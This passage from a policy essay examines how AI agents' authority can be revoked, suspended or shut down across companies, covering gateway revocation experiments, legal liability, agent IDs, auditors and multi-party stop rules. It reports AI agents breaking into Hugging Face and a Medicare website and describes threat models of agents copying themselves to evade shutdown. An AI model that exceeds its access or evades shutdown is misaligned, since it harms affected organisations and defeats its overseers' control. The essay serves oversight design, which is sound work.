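| Withdraw its authority | The furniture maker, as operator | The agent's right to act for the company | Everything, until someone enforces the decision |
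| Stop the process | The company whose computers run it, or sometimes the model developer | New actions by that copy of the agent | Valid credentials, and helper agents on other computers |

The model developer can stop the agent only if the agent has to call the developer's servers. If the furniture maker downloaded the model and runs it on its own machines, the developer cannot shut the agent down.

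An agent can keep doing much of its work after one company blocks it. According to Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), Salesforce had disconnected all of Salesloft's products, not only Drift, by 29 August 2025. Salesloft assured customers that its other AI agents, including those that researched accounts and personalised emails, would keep working from data they had already copied. This was convenient for customers because no one had found anything wrong with those agents, but a faulty agent would have kept working too.

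Helper agents are a further problem. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026), a draft for the IETF that expired in September 2026, describes how an agent can exchange its own company's token for one that another company accepts. Revoking the first token does not necessarily cancel the second, so King and colleagues require tokens to record the whole chain of delegation. The freight company can then see that its booking came from the furniture maker's faulty agent and refuse the next step, which it would have no reason to do if it saw only its own agent's name.

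None of the four acts undoes an order that the supplier has already accepted. Revoking the agent's credential can make things worse for a while, because the agent can't cancel the lorry or the payment without it. So someone else at the furniture maker needs a separate credential and a list of what the agent had started. King and colleagues let old and new credentials overlap during routine renewal so that requests in progress don't fail, but their revocation rules have no similar provision for half-finished work.

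They do distinguish revocation, which should be permanent, from suspension, which the issuer can reverse. A suspended agent may resume only after an administrator or a policy check allows it, and its credential still expires on the original date. Suspension suits a suspicious burst of orders, because the furniture maker can stop the agent before investigating. But a suspension needs the same channels as a revocation to reach other companies.

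### Telling other companies

A company that receives an OAuth token can check it in two main ways. It can ask the issuer about the token at each request, which makes revocation take effect almost immediately but has the same privacy and reliability problems as live status queries for web certificates. Or it can check the token's signature itself, which avoids those problems, but a revoked token will look valid until it expires or the company receives notice of the revocation.

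Many companies compromise by storing the issuer's answer temporarily. King and colleagues suggest refreshing it every few minutes where security matters most and every hour where the risk is lower. With an hourly refresh, an agent that repeats its order every ten minutes could place six more orders, totaling 240,000 hinges, after revocation. If a company can't reach the issuer's service, King and colleagues recommend refusing the agent in high-risk settings. In other settings, they recommend accepting the agent, recording the decision and checking later.

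With shared security signals, the issuer notifies other companies as soon as something changes, instead of waiting for them to ask. The OpenID Foundation's specifications define signed messages for events such as the end of a login session. The sender can push a message to a receiver, or the receiver can poll for new ones. Part of Kolhe's "missing protocol" therefore already exists, but companies have to connect to one another before they can use it. The issuer also has to know where to send the warning, which is difficult if an agent finds its own suppliers. The receiver has to decide whose warnings to obey, because a false one could shut down a competitor's purchasing for a day.

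Short-lived credentials expire on their own, so no warning is needed. King and colleagues recommend access tokens that last minutes to hours, and renewal once half to three-quarters of a credential's lifetime has passed. An agent using one-hour tokens on a three-week purchasing project would therefore renew them 672 to 1,008 times. Each renewal should include a check that the agent still has permission.

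Nobody will approve a thousand renewals by hand, so software has to do it, and it will keep renewing a malfunctioning agent's tokens until someone tells it to stop. The agent also needs a longer-lasting credential to request each new token. In Drift's case these were refresh tokens, which the thief also stole, so short-lived access tokens alone would have given little protection. Finally, a failed renewal can interrupt a long task, for instance after the agent has paid for the hinges but before it has arranged delivery.

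### When a revocation counts as complete

Even a warning that reaches the right company may not stop the agent. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, October 2026) divides a revocation into six stages.

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has queued a signed message |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the message |
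| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has installed the block and returned a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden action has gone through during a set observation period |

A gateway checks an agent's requests before passing them to a tool, such as a database. Large systems have many gateways, each with its own copy of agents' permissions, so a company can receive and store a revocation in one place while its gateways elsewhere keep using the old permissions.

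To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues set up 16 cloud servers with eight gateways. Two receivers each handled revocation messages for four of the gateways. An identity server called Keycloak sent both receivers a signed notice that an agent's session had ended. A test program then sent the gateways 225 requests, each of which would create a file or a database entry if a gateway let it through.

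In normal operation, the gateways refused all 225 requests. The researchers then blocked only the connection between the second receiver and its four gateways. That receiver still stored the revocation and acknowledged it, so Keycloak had confirmation that the message was delivered. But the four gateways let through all 112 requests assigned to them, and each request created a file or entry. After the researchers restored the connection, the gateways again refused every request. The researchers repeated the test 30 times, then another 30 times on a second set of servers, with identical results.

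The 50% failure rate follows from the experiment's design, because the researchers cut off half the gateways and the requests were almost evenly divided, so it is not an estimate of how often revocation fails. The experiment shows that delivery records can look perfect while the agent keeps working. Liu and colleagues also give a short proof based on two cases with identical records up to stage C3. In one case every gateway blocks the agent, and in the other a single gateway never gets the instruction. Any method that uses only those records must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one.

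A second experiment used a live agent, running on GPT-4.1 mini, that chose its own next step. The researchers revoked its authority after its first action. When the gateways worked, the agent made 31 further attempts across 20 runs, and all of them failed. When the revocation had reached the receivers but not the gateways, the agent made 344 further calls, which all went through and made 145 changes to files and databases. The agent mostly gave up once it was refused. A stronger model might look harder for another way in, so the 31 attempts are probably a poor guide to current agents. The agent also completed the task correctly in only four of 60 runs.

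Liu and colleagues propose that an issuer call a revocation complete only after it has a receipt from every gateway and evidence that no forbidden action went through. They wrote a program to check this and tested it on eight cases. The revocation was complete in only one of them. A rule that accepted stage C3 as completion was wrong in the other seven, and one that accepted C4 was wrong in five. The program judged all eight cases correctly, but Liu and colleagues had designed both the program and the cases.

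Resending the message may not help, because a sender that has received an acknowledgement may no longer have a copy. In a simulation with 1,000 gateways, the researchers supplemented pushed messages with a separate repair route. When a fifth of the messages failed to arrive, each gateway let through fewer than one unauthorised request on average, compared with about 50 when gateways only polled a log. When half failed, the repair route still worked, but it needed more messages than the researchers' preset limit.

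Collecting receipts is feasible inside one company, which knows its own gateways, but much harder across companies. The check covers only gateways on a list drawn up beforehand, and the furniture maker may not know every service its agent has used. The hinge supplier may also refuse to show outsiders how its order system is built or its records of actions. It could still send the furniture maker a single signed confirmation that it has blocked the agent, but the furniture maker would have to take the supplier's word for what happened inside its systems.

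### Orders placed after authority has ended

The delay between withdrawing authority and telling everyone about it has legal consequences. In common-law countries, a company that leads others to reasonably believe that someone may act for it can be bound by that person's acts. This "apparent authority" can outlast the real authority. For example, a supplier that has dealt with a purchasing manager for years may keep relying on her orders until it learns, or ought to realise, that she has been dismissed. Many other legal systems protect third parties in a similar way.

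An AI agent is not a legal person, so courts may not apply these rules to it directly and may instead treat its messages as the company's own. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements and lost. They also point out that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it that authority. They propose a register of their own design that ties each agent to an identified legal person.

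If the furniture maker withdraws its agent's authority at nine and the supplier doesn't learn of it until noon, the furniture maker may well have to pay for an order placed at ten. The supplier's position is weaker if the order looks suspicious. A second order for 40,000 hinges might be plausible, but after the tenth in two hours, a reasonable supplier would call the furniture maker to check. An order placed by a thief using a stolen credential is different, because the furniture maker never gave the thief any authority. The outcome might then depend on what security procedures the companies had agreed on and whether either had been careless.

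Liu and colleagues' stages raise a question about when the supplier has received notice. If the supplier's server has stored the revocation but its order system never received it, a court could well decide that the supplier had been told and must bear the loss from its own faulty connection. The companies can avoid this dispute by agreeing in their contract that a signed revocation sent to a named address counts as notice when the supplier's server acknowledges it. The contract could also state what happens to orders that the supplier has already begun to fill.

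### What the victims of OpenAI's agents could stop

All these methods assume that the injured company and the agent's operator have some relationship, or at least that the agent identified itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company in Hugging Face's position can close the accounts and connections it has noticed and fix the weakness that let the agents in, but it cannot stop the agents themselves, which in this case only OpenAI could do. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had developed and tested powerful models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The court has not yet ruled on the claim.

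The victim could do even less when an Australian government website was breached a month earlier. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and messages released to parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then obtained both public and non-public data from a statistics website for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

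OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its staff knew. DigiNotar stayed silent for six weeks, less than OpenAI's 83 days, although OpenAI seems not to have known about the breach for most of that time.

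According to OpenAI, the agent had used no account or password, so Services Australia had no credential to revoke. The agent had instead made the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page. The agency could repair the website only once it knew of the fault, long after the agent had left. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information or kept any lasting access. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister as saying he also believed no personal information had been accessed. Outsiders could not check these claims without the agent's activity logs, which neither side had released by late September.

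Some security researchers doubt that this was a hack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that archived code from the website directed visitors to an address that required no login. But according to OpenAI's email, the agent also read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. Whichever account is right, checking agents' credentials would not have protected a page that required no login.

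OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. The inbox is probably the one advertised on Services Australia's page *Report a cyber security system risk*, which directs people to report cyber-attacks through a separate form run by the Australian Signals Directorate. OpenAI had described the matter as a "security vulnerability". Staff spent several days confirming the fault, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

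## Who should hold each power over agents

Services Australia could not have stopped OpenAI's agent, because it learned of the breach 83 days after it happened. Late discovery caused much of the damage in other cases too.

| Case | Who found the fault | Who decided | How fast | Who bore the cost | Could the decision be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | DigiNotar, which kept quiet, then a Gmail user in Iran | Browser makers | Seven weeks after the first false certificate, but days after exposure | Iranian users, Dutch public bodies | In principle, but DigiNotar went bankrupt |
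| WoSign, 2016 | Outside researchers | Mozilla, Apple, Google | About nine months after the backdating | WoSign and its customers | Yes, on strict terms |
| Symantec, 2015–18 | Google and an outside researcher | Google and Mozilla | 22 months to a final plan, 15 more to full removal | Website owners, some of whom replaced certificates twice | Yes, but Symantec sold the business |
| Entrust, 2024 | Participants in public incident reports | Google, Mozilla, Apple | Google decided 20 days after Entrust's last report | Entrust and its customers | Yes, but Entrust sold the business |
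| DigiCert, 2024 | An outsider who persisted | DigiCert, and a court for one customer | Almost five years unnoticed, then five days | Website owners | No, but they could get new certificates |
| Fina, 2025 | An outside researcher | Microsoft and Fina | 18 months unnoticed, then about nine hours for Microsoft | Fina; no known victims | No, for the revoked certificates |
| Kazakhstan, 2019 | Public from the start | Google and Mozilla | Five weeks | Internet users | Yes, but the state made a new root |
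| Drift, 2025 | Salesloft | Salesloft and Salesforce | 12 days after the first thefts | Hundreds of customers | Access yes, the theft no |
| Medicare website, 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI, on when to give warning | 83 days | Services Australia | There was no credential to revoke |

Scheduled audits did not raise the alarm in any of the nine cases. This partly reflects how the cases were selected, since faults that auditors find and companies fix seldom become famous. Still, the record suggests that giving outsiders public logs to search and a working address for complaints would do more for agents than making yearly audits stricter.

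Exclusion was also harder to reverse than the rules implied. A company whose business depends on being trusted may not survive months of exclusion, so an appeal has to be quick to help.

### Where the comparison with the web fails

When the big browser makers reject a CA, billions of people's browsers stop accepting its certificates. Agents have no such shared checkpoint, because the hinge supplier, the freight company and the bank each run their own software and decide separately whom to accept. Web gatekeepers and payment networks come closest, but an agent that orders on credit through a supplier's own system may use neither. Reid and colleagues write that in open settings, no central party can require agents to have identities or enforce a shutdown everywhere. They add that Let's Encrypt made web certificates nearly universal by giving them away, and that nobody has the standing or the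 funding to do the same for agents.

A website loses its visitors when browsers reject its certificate, but an agent whose credential is rejected can keep acting on services that don't ask for one. Its operator can also run a hundred copies of it. In the worst case that Reid and colleagues describe, an agent copies itself, obtains its own computing power and evades shutdown, so copies that a company believes it has switched off keep acting in its name. Revoking a credential would not stop such copies. Blycha and colleagues cite research by the AI company Anthropic to warn that models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre.

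Mistakes are harder to undo as well. A visitor who sees a browser warning can turn back, but an agent's order may already have started a production run. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes "rollbacks", tools for cancelling or undoing what an agent has done. Chan and colleagues expect merchants to resist, because a merchant cannot plan for demand if customers may undo their orders. Easy reversal would also give developers and users less reason to watch their agents. Chan and colleagues suggest treating rollbacks like insurance, with users paying premiums or a share of the cost.

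The web's lessons about issuers apply to agents better than its lessons about enforcement, because issuers of agent credentials will probably depend on the companies they vouch for, as issuers of web certificates do.

### An ID for each running copy

If the supplier cannot tell the furniture maker's agents apart, it cannot block the faulty one without blocking the rest. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each "instance", meaning one running copy of a system with its own user and history. Part of the ID names the system and part names the copy. The ID also links to information such as test results, past incidents, and the IDs of agents that created this one or that it created.

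In one of their examples, an agent malfunctions and disrupts several online services. Each service blocks it and reports its ID to the deployer, the organisation that runs the agent for its user. The deployer sees several complaints about the same ID, investigates, and may shut the agent down. Without the ID, each service could cancel the access token it had issued, but the deployer might not realise that the complaints concerned one agent.

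The scheme fails if someone can alter an ID in transit, forge one, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption prevents alteration, and digital signatures expose forgeries. The deployer must also tie the ID to everything the agent sends, so that no one can use it for another agent.

Other weaknesses are not technical. A deployer may ignore complaints. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers has no outside deployer. Users can lend their IDs, and if a thief misuses one, investigators may blame an innocent person. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend only limited trials, mainly where agents make payments or contact people, and would still let agents without IDs use services. Allowing access without an ID seems right for reading web pages, but a supplier would be sensible to insist on one before accepting a large order on credit from a stranger.

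An ID for a copy of an agent does not show who is responsible for that copy. In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues add "identity binding", which links an agent to a person or company. The name need not be public, because an intermediary could hold it and release it when someone has a legal claim, much as internet providers identify customers for criminal investigations.

### What each party knows and wants

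Six kinds of party could plausibly hold power over an agent.

| Party | What it knows | How fast it can act | What it wants | Who can hold it to account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The agent's task, limits and open orders | Minutes, once someone notices | To keep the agent working | Business partners and courts |
| Model developer | How the model behaves for many customers | Minutes if the model runs on its servers, otherwise not at all | To keep customers and avoid scandal | Customers, courts and regulators |
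| Issuer | Who holds which credential | Minutes, plus the time for the news to spread | To keep the customers who pay it | Whoever admits issuers |
| Receiving service | The requests it receives | At once | To protect itself, and sometimes to keep out rivals | Customers and competition authorities |
| Independent body | What the others show it | Days or weeks | Depends on who funds it | Its founders and courts |
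| State | Company records, and what it can compel others to reveal | Usually weeks or months | Public safety, but also political aims | Courts and voters, in some countries |

Neither the furniture maker nor the supplier should hold every power over the agent. The furniture maker knows best whether it needs 40,000 more hinges, but it also has the most reason to hope that a strange order is harmless. The supplier is the first to see the repeated orders, but it can't see the agent's instructions.

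### Admitting issuers and issuing identities

Each receiving service should decide which issuers it accepts, because it bears the loss if an issuer is careless. Most services will want to use a list that someone else maintains. In the cases above, root programs, not auditors or the CA/Browser Forum, excluded every CA that lost its place, which is good evidence that whoever keeps a list needs the power to exclude issuers. The cases are much weaker evidence about who should keep the lists for agents. A new registry would not face the pressure that a browser maker does from users who will blame it for fraud.

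Several competing lists, kept by trade associations, payment networks or independent bodies, would be safer than one if suppliers can easily switch between them. A state is the right authority on which company owns a name, as the EU's rules for websites assume, but that does not justify making suppliers accept orders from every issuer the state approves.

Issuing certificates is best split between an outside issuer and the furniture maker. The outside issuer would check the company and record which legal person answers for its agents. The furniture maker would issue certificates to the individual agents, since only it knows which ones it is running. The name constraint that Nguyen and Husain tested would stop it from issuing certificates for other companies' agents. Model developers are a poor choice for the outside issuer because they would learn who trades with whom and might favour agents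 that run on their own models. Google has a similar conflict of interest as both a CA and a browser maker.

### Auditors for the AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December, the companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

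The controls are meant partly to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That would cover what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face and the Medicare website. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

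CAs also hire their own auditors, but those auditors apply common rules, and root programs can exclude a CA because of an auditor's report. The December timetable has no date for a common audit standard and sets no consequence for a bad report. It also applies only to the companies that signed it. An audit of OpenAI would not show whether the furniture maker had given its agent a sensible spending limit. Chan and colleagues also warn that certifying developers may achieve little if many users modify and run their own agents.

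Chan and colleagues also give a discouraging example of voluntary certification. TRUSTe, now called TrustArc, often certified websites' privacy policies without any checks. A 2009 study by Edelman found that the sites it had certified were significantly less trustworthy than sites without its certificate, possibly because dubious sites had more to gain from being certified.

An auditor should therefore answer to those who rely on its report. Whoever keeps a list of issuers could choose the auditor and charge the issuer for the work. This would go further than what the Dutch agency Logius did with penetration tests after the DigiNotar breach.

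### Refusing, revoking and shutting down

Local refusal needs less justification than any other way to cut off an agent. A supplier should be free to refuse any request at once, without anyone's permission, because the agent can still deal with other suppliers. This argument weakens as the service grows. A company that screens a fifth of the web, or a shop with its own competing agent, should give reasons for refusing.

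The issuer should hold the power to revoke a credential, and should use it immediately when the operator asks. If anyone else complains, the issuer should suspend the credential while it investigates, because complaints can be false. Reid and colleagues describe how one party can pose as many. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people. Ten complaints about the furniture maker may come from one competitor, so an issuer should act only on complaints from companies it can identify. Issuers also have a reason to delay revocation, as Entrust did, so list keepers should treat slow revocation as grounds for excluding an issuer.

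The operator should normally control shutdown, since it knows what the agent has left unfinished. But the operator may be unreachable, incompetent or dishonest, so someone else also needs the power to stop the agent. The natural choices are the company whose computers run the agent and a developer that hosts its model. Since neither knows whether a sudden stop will leave a payment half made, their contracts should let them use this power only in a few emergencies, such as an ongoing break-in.

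Even then they may hesitate. Reid and colleagues find it unclear what legal protection a company would have if it ordered a halt across many services. A cloud company will tend to wait if it fears a lawsuit from the customer it stops but not from the strangers it would protect. A law could protect companies that stop an agent in good faith and promptly report doing so.

States are usually too slow for the first response. California, for example, sued OpenAI four months after the attack on Hugging Face. But only a state can compel an unwilling operator to stop, and it can do so only where it can enforce its orders.

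### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A developer with lasting control over its model can protect third parties from a faulty agent, but that control also makes customers dependent on the developer. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company later sought assurances that its Claude models would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. The talks failed, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation restricts the use of Claude by the military and by contractors in their Pentagon work.

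On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation. Press Rundown reports that the majority held that the Pentagon had enough grounds to conclude that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national-security risk. A month earlier, a court in San Francisco had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unlawful.

Customers have good reason to worry about a developer's lasting influence. An army does not want a supplier to change or withdraw a tool during an operation, and the furniture maker would not want its purchasing to stop because of a contract dispute. But removing the developer's influence also removes a way to stop a dangerous agent when the operator will not. A narrow emergency power, with a record of each use and prompt notice to the customer, would give both sides some of what they need. It would not have settled this dispute,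 which was about what the Pentagon was allowed to use Claude for.

The designation also goes further than a customer's refusal to buy, because it binds other companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued in its rehearing request that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. TrustCor complained about Microsoft in much the same terms but, unlike Anthropic, could not take its complaint to judges. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018.

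### Who hears an appeal

Whoever made a decision should not also hear the appeal. An independent reviewer, paid by all the participants and chosen in advance, could decide within two working days whether a suspension should continue. The agent should stay suspended during the review if there is evidence of a stolen key or a break-in. The reviewer would hear cases about issuers, list keepers and large platforms, but not about a small supplier that turns away one customer.

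Root programs have no outside appeal, so the web offers almost no direct evidence on how well one would work. In Alegeus, the customer went to court instead, and the court lacked some of the contract documents. A specialist reviewer with the right documents would probably do better, though no private reviewer can prevent a company from going to court.

### A suspicious order, from alarm to restoration

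Suppose the furniture maker's agent orders 40,000 hinges at 9:00 and repeats the order at 9:10 and 9:20. The supplier's system accepts the first order but holds the other two because it has a rule against repeating a customer's largest order on the same day. At 9:22 it sends the agent's ID and the signed orders to the furniture maker's emergency contact and to the issuer.

Nobody at the furniture maker answers. After 15 minutes the issuer suspends that agent for 24 hours, as its contract allows, and tells the freight company and the bank. The furniture maker's other agents keep working. At 9:50 a manager sees the warning, stops the program and saves its records. She uses her own credential to confirm the first order, keep one lorry and cancel the duplicate bookings.

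The review needs both companies' records to explain the repeated orders. It first has to rule out a thief, and the furniture maker's records show that all three orders came from its own computer and that nobody had changed the agent's instructions. The supplier's records show that it had changed the format of its order confirmations that morning, so the agent took each confirmation for an error and ordered again.

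The reviewers also find that the agent checked its spending limit only once, at the start of the task. Reid and colleagues give an example of the same flaw. A company cuts its purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation, but the agent never checks again and closes a deal above the new limit.

The furniture maker corrects both faults and replays the morning's messages to test the repair. At 16:00 the issuer lifts the suspension. If a thief had copied the key, the issuer would have revoked the credential permanently and the agent would have needed a new key. For the first week, the agent may place one order a day, and a person approves each one. The supplier decides for itself and accepts orders again the next morning. The incident and its cause stay linked to the agent's ID so that later partners do not mistake the incident for a theft.

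The suspension cost the furniture maker most of a day's purchasing. It would have cost the same if the three orders had been genuine.

### Three parties who can stop an agent

How often honest agents suffer such a loss depends on how many parties must agree to stop an agent. Suppose three parties can each call for a stop, and their errors are independent. Each party calls for a stop on 1% of honest agents and fails to call for one on 10% of dangerous agents.

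| Rule | Honest agents stopped | Dangerous agents missed |
|---|---|---|
| One party decides alone | 1% | 10% |
| Any one of three can stop the agent | 1 − 0.99³ = 2.97% | 0.1³ = 0.1% |
| Two of three must agree | 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03% | 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% |
| All three must agree | 0.01³ = 0.0001% | 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% |

Requiring two of three parties to agree stops fewer honest agents and misses fewer dangerous ones than relying on a single decision-maker. Whether it is also better than letting any one of the three act alone depends on how common dangerous agents are and how much harm they do. If ten agents in 10,000 are dangerous, letting any one party act stops about 297 honest agents and almost certainly catches all ten dangerous ones. Requiring two stops about three honest agents and misses 0.28 dangerous ones on average. Letting any one party act therefore catches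 0.27 more dangerous agents on average but wrongly stops about 294 more honest ones, so it is better only if a missed agent does at least about 1,100 times as much harm as a wrongful stop.

A break-in at a bank might well do that much harm, but a duplicate order for hinges would not. The parties can also reduce the harm from wrongful stops by keeping them short. Any one party could suspend an agent for a day, but two would have to agree to extend the suspension or revoke the credential.

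These figures are too optimistic, because real errors are rarely independent. In 2011, the Dutch government and Mozilla both relied on DigiNotar's word when they accepted its government certificates. Wrongful stops can have a common cause too, as when sanctions led several foreign CAs to cut off Russian organisations around the same time.

AI monitoring could make this worse. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model share its blind spots, and that models tend to go along with a consensus instead of checking it. They cite research in which one persuasive hostile agent lowered the accuracy of a group debate by 10 to 40 percentage points.

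Error rates are much higher when the parties' mistakes share a cause. Suppose each party still misses 10% of dangerous agents, but half of those misses have a common cause that makes all three fail together. If any one party can stop an agent, the share of dangerous agents missed rises from 0.1% to 5%. If half of the false alarms are also shared, requiring two parties to agree stops 0.5% of honest agents instead of 0.03%, about 17 times as many.

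The three parties should therefore differ in what they can see, who pays them and which government they obey. The furniture maker, its issuer and its cloud company would be a poor choice if the furniture maker pays the other two and all three use the same monitoring model. The bank sees payments and the supplier sees orders, so they are less likely to miss the same fault, although both still lose business if they stop a good customer.
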